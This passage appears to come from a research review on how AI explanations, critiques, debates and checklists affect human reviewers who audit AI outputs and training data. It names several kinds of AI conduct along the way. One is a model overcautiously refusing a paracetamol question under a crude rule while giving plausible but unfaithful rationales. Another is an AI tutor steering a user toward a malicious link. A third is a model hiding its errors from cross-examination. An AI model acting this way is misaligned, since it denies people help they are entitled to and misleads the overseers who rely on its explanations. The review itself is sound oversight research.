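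Paying people more did not solve the problem. In a separate test, workers earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Unassisted workers offered the bonus scored 67% on sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61% without it. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement still did much worse on those sentences, so low motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

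By a later wave, the same pool of workers had more fact-checking experience. Unassisted workers judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly. Those who saw every layer, including confidence, judged 70.0% correctly, so the fullest display now lowered overall accuracy as well. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference. As people improve, they have less to gain from an assistant, but its wrong verdicts can still mislead them.

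### Explanations compared with source passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues had found this contrast between explanations and quotes two years earlier, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They gave 80 online workers claims that people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia passages and others saw an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict. When ChatGPT was right, workers with its explanation judged 87% of claims correctly, compared with 79% for those with passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, those with its explanation judged only 35% correctly, compared with 54% with passages and 49% with no help.

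Overall accuracy was similar, at 74% with explanations and 73% with passages, but explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. A project that tracked only accuracy and speed would therefore have favored explanations. Showing both together did not clearly help. Workers who had both were right 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong, although with only 16 people in each group this could be noise.

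When workers did notice that an explanation was wrong, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that supported the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so reviewers may have lost one of their best ways to spot errors.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a task that resembles checking a dataset. They showed 162 people tables of details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The team had planted plausible errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation from a language model that the team had prompted to justify the answer.

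| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (inferred) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Average time per correct decision | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

The inferred row is calculated from acceptance and accuracy. Accepting a right answer raises both, while accepting a wrong one raises only acceptance, so with 30% of answers wrong, the share of errors caught is (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. People with explanations missed about three in five errors, but their overall accuracy was not significantly lower than the other groups' because they accepted about 98% of correct answers.

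All three groups were about equally confident. People with explanations trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than the other groups did, but they did not rate their supporting material as more trustworthy than the other groups rated theirs. The extra acceptance came mainly from answers that were lists or summaries, and on these answers people with explanations were also less accurate than people with the full article. For simple details, such as a location, the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with explanations still accepted more answers than people with the three paragraphs.

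People in the explanation group could not open the article, so the study tested explanations as a replacement for the source. The result may also understate how persuasive a one-sided explanation can be, because the model sometimes wrote, contrary to its prompt, that an answer was incorrect, and Irons and colleagues left those explanations in.

*PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing AI answers back to research papers, summarises another recent experiment with a similar result. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while checkable sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

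### Explanations compared with a bare answer

The evidence is more mixed on whether reviewers who will see the AI's answer anyway are better off also seeing the reasons for it.

Early evidence suggested that explanations don't help reviewers catch errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 people, who judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer and confidence tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

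*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used a task where people could not easily check the answer. School leavers judged AI answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. When shown only the answer, people accepted 54% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. When also shown an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, they accepted 58% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones.

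These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, and the difference of four percentage points on wrong answers is well within chance for groups of 25 people who each saw four wrong answers. Showing people arguments both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 47%.

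In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents they could open with a click. People chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used 39.5% of wrong verdicts when an explanation justified the verdict and 35.5% when there was no explanation, but this difference was not significant. They used 32% when the explanation described why the AI was uncertain.

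Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups that had them. Their decisions were not clearly worse, perhaps because most people still opened some of the documents. A reviewer with hundreds of items might open fewer documents, and would then depend more on the explanation.

Early trials of that experiment suggest that the wording of the task matters too. People asked whether a claim was true often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore asked instead whether people would use the AI's prediction, which focused them on the AI. Many review tools present a label for the reviewer to approve, which is closer to the second question.

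*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for explanations. People answered ten LSAT questions with the help of a model that was wrong on four of them. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answers chose the correct answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also saw its explanations. When the model was right, people who saw explanations also agreed with it more often, 89% of the time compared with 62.5%. Overall accuracy was 48.5% without explanations and 72.5% with them.

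An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. This may be why the explanations helped, although Bansal and colleagues used the same type of question and found no such benefit. The newer explanations came from ChatGPT-5 and may have been clearer. Each group had only 20 people, and those who saw explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

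Explanations did not help in the same researchers' experiments with visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to about 50%. The explanation left their accuracy unchanged but made them more confident. In another experiment, people who saw a language model's written explanations recovered from 16% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

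The table compares how often people resisted the AI's errors in these experiments. The tasks and definitions differ, so comparisons work better across a row than down a column.

| | With an explanation | With source passages instead | With only the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 35% | 54% | |
| Jain and colleagues | about 45% | 64% | |
| Irons and colleagues | about 40% | about 81% | |
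| Palod and colleagues | 42% | | 46% |
| Warren and colleagues, with evidence a click away | 61% | | 65% |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | 48% | | 28% |

Reviewers did better with source passages than with explanations in every comparison, by 19 to 41 percentage points. Explanations had no consistent effect compared with showing the answer alone. This suggests that the main drawback of explanations in an audit is that reviewers read them instead of the material they are supposed to check.

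### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for the mixed results. They argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. If reading and testing an explanation takes as long as doing the task, they may as well trust the AI. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

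In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people followed the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who saw explanations followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

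A simple inequality captures the idea. A reviewer checks an item when

p × b > c

where p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, b is what catching an error is worth to them, and c is the cost of the cheapest reliable check. A good explanation lowers c. The trouble is that an explanation can also lower p, because a fluent argument makes an error seem less likely. Suppose catching an error is worth 400 seconds of a reviewer's effort. With a bare label, they think there is a 15% chance of an error, so a check is worth up to 60 seconds, and they make one that takes 50. A rationale cuts the check to 20 seconds but also cuts their estimate of the chance of an error to 4%. A check is now worth only 16 seconds, so they skip it, even though it has become much cheaper.

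The results from Irons and colleagues fit this pattern, since people with explanations worked fastest and trusted the AI most. Jain and colleagues' bonus raised b but did not stop workers from following bad reasoning, which may have convinced them that there was no error to find.

Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because a reviewer can see whether a proposed route runs into a wall. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged whether a model's answers to competition-level maths problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. These students had passed a maths test and could often check the answers themselves, so the working added little.

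Zhu and colleagues then used AI models as stand-ins for human readers, after finding moderate agreement between the two. They looked at one small model's wrong answers that the AI readers had accepted without seeing an explanation. When shown the explanation, the AI readers caught 72% of these errors before the model went through preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that people like, but only 60% afterwards. More accurate models also tended to write explanations that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. If the same holds for human reviewers, explanations may become less useful as the models that write them improve.

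Neither rewording the explanations nor adding expressions of doubt helped the AI readers. They improved only when the explanation contained new information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem or the result of an outside fact-check. Jain and colleagues' quotes also gave readers information that did not depend on the AI's reasoning.

### What a rationale can leave out

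A model's explanation may not describe what led it to its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility (how convincing and clear it seems to a reader) and its faithfulness (how well it reflects the model's decision process). A plausible but unfaithful explanation may give people confidence in an answer for reasons that had nothing to do with how the model chose it.

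Readers seem to be poor at telling whether an explanation reflects the AI's actual reasoning. Palod and colleagues asked people whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after the answer already existed, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, the intermediate text that the answering model had produced on its way to the answer. Even those traces may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

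This matters less when a reviewer only wants to know whether one label is right, because a sound argument can support a label regardless of why the model chose it. It matters much more when auditors are looking for systematic faults. Suppose the model in the paracetamol example refuses any question that mentions both a medicine and alcohol. It could write a different, sensible-sounding rationale for each refusal, citing liver damage in one and the value of a pharmacist's advice in another. Reviewers who assess the refusals one at a time would see what look like careful decisions. They would be more likely to notice the crude rule if they ignored the rationales and compared the refused questions.

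Software can still use rationales to help find errors. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right (2026)* reports that, when models label classroom conversations, the wording of their rationales helps predict which labels are wrong. A project could use these predictions to send doubtful items to people without showing them the rationales. The method worked better on errors by OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 than on those by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so a project would need to test it on the model it was auditing.

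*It's Not Just Labeling* (2025) describes a similar system that Wang, Kim and colleagues built in 2024. A language model wrote labels and explanations, a separate verifier picked out the labels most likely to be wrong, and people relabelled those. Combining human annotators with AI explanations improved labelling overall. Some of that gain may have come from choosing the right items to review. Reviewers can also do better overall but worse on the items the AI got wrong, as the Google DeepMind workers who saw reasoning and a judgement did.

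### Rationales for value judgements

All of these experiments used tasks with a correct answer. A rationale for how a model ought to behave combines several kinds of claim, and it makes some easier to check than others. In the paracetamol example, the rationale includes the claim that alcohol raises the danger, which a reviewer can look up. It also implies that the self-harm part of the principle applies, and a reviewer can reread the principle to judge whether that is reasonable.

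The decision then depends on whether the risk of giving the information outweighs the risk of leaving the person to guess. The reviewer has to weigh those risks just as they would without a rationale. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' terms, the explanation has not reduced the effort of the check that matters most. It may still make an error seem less likely, because everything it says is true. The main fault in the paracetamol rationale is that it never mentions that the principle also calls for useful health information, or that the person asked how much they could take "safely". Reading the rationale more carefully would not reveal either point.

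The findings on lists and summaries support the same conclusion. Explanations did the most harm when an answer combined information from several parts of an article, and a judgement about values usually requires that kind of synthesis. This is only an analogy, since people in that experiment could in principle have settled every case by reading the article.

The benefit of showing quotes may not carry over fully either. Quotes save a fact-checker the work of finding the right web page, but a reviewer of a short training example already has the whole question on the screen. An AI that highlighted "drinks wine most evenings" but not "safely" would also be suggesting a verdict without stating one. Quotes seem more promising for long material, such as a transcript of a model working through hundreds of steps, where a reviewer must find the few questionable ones, but none of these experiments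 tested that.

Jain and colleagues observe that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about what people prefer. If so, steering reviewers towards the AI's view could do more damage in an audit of values than in fact-checking, because the audit exists to collect the reviewers' own views. The damage would also be harder to detect. The Google DeepMind team could show that its fullest display made errors harder to catch because trained fact-checkers had already established which sentences were accurate. The team points out that there may be no good source of gold labels for questions of moral reasoning, and without them auditors could not tell a persuasive rationale from a correct one.

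## Do AI critiques and two-sided arguments make reviewers more independent?

Experiments only partly support the idea that AI critiques and opposing arguments make reviewers more independent by giving them a reason to doubt the first answer they see. Reviewers who work from a critic's list report more faults, but mostly by accepting what is on the list. People who read arguments for both answers move less towards the AI's own answer. But in two studies by Recchia and colleagues, neither two-sided arguments nor AI-written checklists made people more accurate overall. People who researched a question after seeing the AI's answer also became more confident in it, even when it was wrong.

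### Why a critique might work better than a rationale

A rationale can make checking easier and still lead reviewers to skip the check, because it makes an error seem less likely. A critique should make an error seem more likely, and it should also make checking easier, because confirming a fault someone has pointed out takes less effort than searching for one.

Suppose again that catching an error is worth 400 seconds of a reviewer's effort. If the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a fault described in a critique is real, checking it is worth up to 200 seconds and may take only 20.

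The same reasoning suggests how critiques could fail. A reviewer who thinks the critic is nearly always right has little reason to check the faults it lists, and will repeat any that are made up. A reviewer given two faults may assume that a good critic would have listed any others. If they put the chance of a further fault at 4%, looking for it is worth only 16 seconds of their time.

### Working from a critic's list

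OpenAI tested how AI critiques affect human reviewers in 2022 and 2024, using models much weaker than today's. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked reviewers to list every fault they could find in short summaries of long passages. Some reviewers also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, ranked by the model's estimate of each one's helpfulness. These reviewers could adopt a critique with one click and then edit its wording.

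Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. The person who wrote each misleading summary planted a flaw in it and later judged whether reviewers had found that flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
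| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid faults listed per summary (inferred) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The critic clearly helped, although more than half of the reviewers who had it still missed the planted flaw. In a separate test, people rated the model's critiques as helpful much less often than human ones, yet the valid share of the faults reviewers listed stayed at 71%, so they probably filtered out many of the bad critiques. But because they listed more faults in total, they also listed about 70% more invalid ones. A developer who rewrites training examples in response to each listed fault would therefore make more needless rewrites.

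It is harder to tell whether reviewers looked beyond the list. Across all the summaries, reviewers with critiques listed about 50% more faults than those without, but they adopted about as many from the model as unaided reviewers found in total. This implies that they wrote only about half as many criticisms of their own as unaided reviewers did. Some of that drop is harmless, since reviewers don't need to write out a fault that is already on the list. The number of valid faults classed as novel rose from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, but this was within the margin of error. Reviewers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

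McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied more experienced reviewers. These were contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data, with a median of five years' Python experience. They spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code. In the assisted condition, their review form already contained comments from CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to find bugs.

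One published example shows what such a list could look like. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have accepted files in a folder with a similar name. CriticGPT pointed out this security hole. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, calling this a possible vulnerability.

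Contractors often deleted the critic's comments or kept them unchanged, but less often reworded them or added their own. The finished reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's own reviews, but more than those of unaided contractors. They covered the serious problems better than unaided reviews did, but no better than the critic alone. When other contractors compared reviews without knowing who had written them, they preferred assisted reviews to unaided ones 60% of the time, and the critic's own reviews to unaided ones 63% of the time. The contractors therefore seem to have helped mainly by removing false claims, and there is little sign that they found bugs the critic had missed.

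This matters for an audit because a person who only removes items from a list cannot correct its omissions. Saunders and colleagues also found evidence that a model may be able to recognise a poor answer but not describe what is wrong with it, so a short critique is weak evidence that an example is sound.

In something close to a data audit, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that one reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these examples did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer looked at the example along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the example's rating. Second reviewers who saw "flawless" examples without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

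The gap between 24% and 6% may have arisen because the critic picked out worse examples, showed reviewers real faults they would have overlooked, or persuaded them that minor faults were serious. To separate these causes, the team would have needed to know which faults were real and to have people review the same examples with and without the critique. Still, in the other 76% of cases reviewers did not agree that the critic had found a serious problem, so they were not simply deferring to it.

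Critiques that improve a reviewer's list of faults do not necessarily improve the verdict. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They could not run the code. Showing them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices, apparently because the critic could not find the bugs either. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce others, and that consistent biases in the labels could harm training. A critic's blind spot can affect the whole dataset rather than just the items one reviewer sees.

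### Questioning the model

Reviewers can also test an answer by questioning the model that gave it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an imperfect model. People working with the model did better than the model alone or people without it. Participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, which suggested that ordinary people could expose a model's errors by questioning it carefully.

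Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and reached a less hopeful explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). In a replication by the original team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who reset the conversation, a common step in cross-examination, were also less likely to be right. On reading comprehension, conversation length made no difference.

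These are correlations, and people may ask more about questions they find hard. But the pattern also fits people answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest, which requires no skill at judging the model's arguments.

For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-choice questions. The model gets 70 right, including 20 of those 30. If the person answers their 30 and copies the model on the other 70, the pair gets 80 right, compared with 70 for the model alone and about 48 for the person alone, guessing on the 70 they don't know. The person has not caught any errors by examining the model's output. If a newer model also knew all 30 answers, the pair would do no better than the model alone.

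Recchia and colleagues designed their first study to rule out that strategy. They gave 192 people questions few would know how to answer, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-choice questions, and GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. People gave a probability for each answer, chatted with the model, and then gave a final probability. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always, and taught them to reset the chat and ask again in different words to expose contradictions.

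People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave to a direct question.

On the questions the model had got wrong, people reached the right answer in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model argued for the right answer this time, so the person could succeed by agreeing with it. In 40, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from separate replies, or both. The rest were mostly lucky guesses and slips. Questioning the model can therefore help, but much of its success came from the model's inconsistency. The researchers point out that it would be far less useful against a model that held a mistaken view consistently or concealed its errors.

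### Arguments for both answers

Before the chat, half of the people in this study also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This reduced the influence of the model's own answer. In a typical case, the odds that people gave to that answer rose about fivefold without the arguments and about threefold with them. Someone who began at 53%, the starting point implied by the study's statistical model, would end at about 85% without the arguments and about 77% with them.

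People who read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the difference would be very unlikely by chance (p < .001). Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved from before the chat to after it. Because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, a benefit confined to those questions is hard to see in overall accuracy. A 12-point gain on them, with no change elsewhere, would raise the total by three points.

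Reading both arguments does not seem to have made people better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Both groups moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, and reading both arguments did not significantly widen this difference. The arguments apparently made people more cautious about the model in general, which may be useful in an audit meant to find errors. However, people who read both arguments had a worse Brier score (0.376 compared with 0.329, where lower is better), which penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. This is probably because confidently deferring to the model scores well when the model is usually right.

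Other evidence on two-sided arguments is also mixed. Palod and colleagues found that arguments for and against an answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers, while the debate in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study made no significant difference. More favourable results for AI debate often come from experiments that compare it with a single AI adviser that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Deferring to that adviser gives the right answer only half the time, which leaves a lot of room for a second adviser to improve accuracy. A reviewer of training data, however, usually sees the model's preferred answer, which may be right nine times in ten. When Recchia and colleagues published their study, they knew of no public experiment in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten simply showing people a modern frontier model's preferred answer and its argument.

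Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a variation that is easier to build into a review tool. They showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a brief explanation of each. The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual research, reading long texts and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. The team used this display only for the model's low-confidence answers, where a developer would most want human help. The results below come from 122 such questions.

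| | People unaided | People shown two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Model's main answer was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's main answer was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The 17.4-point gain where the model was right is statistically significant, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong is not. The true effect where it was wrong could plausibly be anything from a 2-point loss to a 13-point gain. The model alone was right on 37.7% of the questions, almost the same share as people who saw its two candidates.

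The display did no clear harm when the model was wrong, whereas in Jain and colleagues' study, people who saw a single wrong verdict with its reasoning did worse than people with no help. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but showing a second candidate may reduce the harm from a wrong verdict. The display still did not make people independent of the model. They adopted its suggestion in 61% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 77% where it was right.

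The order of the candidates also seems to have mattered. Xu and colleagues read through questions where people had failed to use a correct suggestion and noticed that the right answer was often listed second. They concluded that people anchored on the first candidate and discounted the other. This evidence comes from a small number of questions, and the team did not vary the order experimentally. If the effect holds up, a tool that always lists the model's preferred label first would lose part of the benefit of showing an alternative.

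### When the AI writes the checklist

A developer could also ask the AI to suggest what a reviewer should check, rather than to argue against itself. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their second study, which gave people far more time. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that its answers were right most of the time (the actual figure was 75%). Half of the freelancers also saw a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

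One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed in a single word. The checklist sensibly gave high priority to looking up both words, and lower priority to checking whether the rest of the sentence was correct and whether Lojban had a better way to express the idea.

The checklists did not help. Freelancers with checklists were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with checklists did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus for correct answers.

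In a further analysis, people with checklists moved towards GPT-4's answer less than people without them when it was right, but just as much when it was wrong. The extra questions seem to have made people doubt good answers without helping them reject bad ones. Poor questions may be part of the reason, since experts thought that only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful. But the experts found at least one useful question on every list for a wrong answer, so people often had a useful question and did not benefit from it.

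An AI-written checklist can also leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues tested a method in which GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller ones, gave people the ones it was unsure about, and combined the answers. The method helped with factual questions that required several look-ups, but it failed on all 17 transcripts in which people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about matters such as weeds and ground-cover plants, and none about the tutor's conduct.

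GPT-5-mini wrote the final answers here, so a person reading the whole transcript might have noticed the malicious link. But the result does show the danger of letting a model define what the reviewer looks at. In the paracetamol example, a reviewer might get a checklist with questions about whether alcohol raises the danger of an overdose and whether pharmacists give dosing advice. The reviewer could answer both correctly without considering whether the refusal was a mistake.

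### How research can strengthen a wrong belief

The freelancers recorded their confidence before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they saw it, and after their research. They were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong and independent research should have lowered their confidence. This happened even in the second wave, when they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

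Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. An answer with a wrong conclusion may contain many true statements, and people may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one. In the Lojban example, someone could verify the word for "funeral" and the general structure of the sentence and feel reassured, although both options shared these. They needed to check the one word that differed. A data reviewer who confirms every fact in a plausible rationale could be reassured in the same way.

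A small comparison group suggests that seeing the AI's answer first may make some people less accurate than they would be alone. Ten people did the same task using only web searches and were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as the groups that saw GPT-4's answers. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with four to six in the other groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

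This is only suggestive, because the ten people were not part of the randomised experiment. But it is what we would expect if seeing the AI's answers drew people towards the AI's own score of 75%, since anyone who accepted all 48 answers would get exactly that score. Average scores don't show this loss of independence. If five people each have a separate 73% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right about 87% of the time, but if all five follow the same AI, their majority can do no better than the AI. Real reviewers find the same questions hard, so combining their answers would improve accuracy by less than in the independent case.

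Hiding the AI's answer may not completely remove its influence. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators can often guess what a model would say, and that this guess may affect them before any oversight method begins. A reviewer who has approved 30 refusals of questions about medicines can probably predict the label on the next one, and may start from that prediction even without seeing the label.

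### Critiques of behaviour and values

The critic experiments used code partly because bugs are relatively easy to agree on. Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed much more when they could compare the critiques with a description of a known bug. Reviewers rarely have such a reference for critiques of a model's behaviour. They would have to decide whether a complaint such as "this answer is paternalistic" identifies a real fault, so invented faults would be harder to filter out.

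Xu and colleagues' transcripts of AI assistants provide a little evidence on judgements about behaviour. On the 17 transcripts in their low-confidence test, unaided people judged correctly in 26 of 51 cases, and people who saw the model's two candidate answers did so in 35 of 51. When the suggestions changed the majority's answer from wrong to right, the assistant had been misbehaving, and the model's explanation seems to have made people reconsider conduct they would have dismissed as harmless. The sample is very small, and whether an assistant was secretly pursuing another goal is still a question of fact. But the results support the basic case for a critic, that it can draw attention to something people would otherwise overlook.

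An opposing argument could also help with a judgement about values, for the same reason. An argument for answering the paracetamol question would show the reviewer the points that the rationale for refusing left out. The reviewer would then see both risks, but would still have to weigh them.

That benefit depends on the quality of the opposing argument, which in self-generated alignment data might come from the same model that proposed the refusal. If the model's best argument for answering was that users dislike being refused, the weak opposition would make the refusal look more justified. In a factual task, a reviewer might discover that an argument is weak by looking something up. When judging a refusal, they would have to think of the better argument themselves, as they would in a blind review.

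## Are experts and practised reviewers less affected?

Experts follow wrong AI suggestions less often than beginners, but they still follow many of them. Most of the experiments described so far used online workers or students. In one experiment on mammograms, radiologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience were right less than half the time when an AI had suggested a wrong rating. Training and accountability have reduced errors in some experiments, but neither has removed them.

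### Warnings, reminders and a second person

In the flight-task experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students followed most of the aid's wrong directives although they knew it was fallible. Skitka also reports a follow-up that tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew the simulation alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's directives against their gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

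| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors cut commission errors by about a third and was the only intervention that made a significant difference. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which had no effect. Adding a second crew member had no effect either, although that person also had multiplication problems to solve. A second reviewer with their own queue might help just as little.

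None of the remedies reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. This may be because people remember the warning and check when they receive a directive, but have no such prompt when an alert is missing. A data reviewer who has learned about automation bias might therefore examine the label on the screen more carefully and still overlook a fault that the AI's critique left out.

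The evidence on accountability is mixed. In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters held them accountable.

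*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment in which holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps being held accountable by the experimenters added little for pilots already responsible for passengers' lives.

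The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues they had expected but that weren't there. An audit log in which reviewers record what they checked could therefore be wrong even if they fill it in honestly.

Whether reviewers are accountable for speed or accuracy probably matters too. A manager who counts items per hour makes them accountable for speed. They can be held accountable for accuracy only if someone later discovers their mistakes, which may never happen with a label about how a model should behave.

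### Why practice may not help

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's results fit this, as even the students who had learned about the errors followed more than two wrong directives out of six.

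Their explanation is that people who have a reliable aid turn their attention to other work, especially when they have several tasks at once. Because the aid is usually right, they rarely suffer for this, so they learn to check less. They may also look at the right information without properly taking it in. On this account, practice could make a reviewer worse at catching errors, because someone who has checked a thousand correct labels has learned that checking rarely finds a mistake. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, too, practised workers were less accurate with the AI's fullest display than without it.

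An eye-tracking experiment on breast screening partly supports this account. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases. Six weeks later, they examined the same cases again with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

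Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second in these images, 0.44 compared with 0.47 without the AI. This rate fell by only about 6%, while detection fell by almost half, so reduced searching seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. Readers may also have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

The AI's false alarms did much less harm. On 14 cases without cancer where the AI had wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news site's report on the study, shows one such case. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the AI, even though it displayed three prompts. The prompts had suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers.

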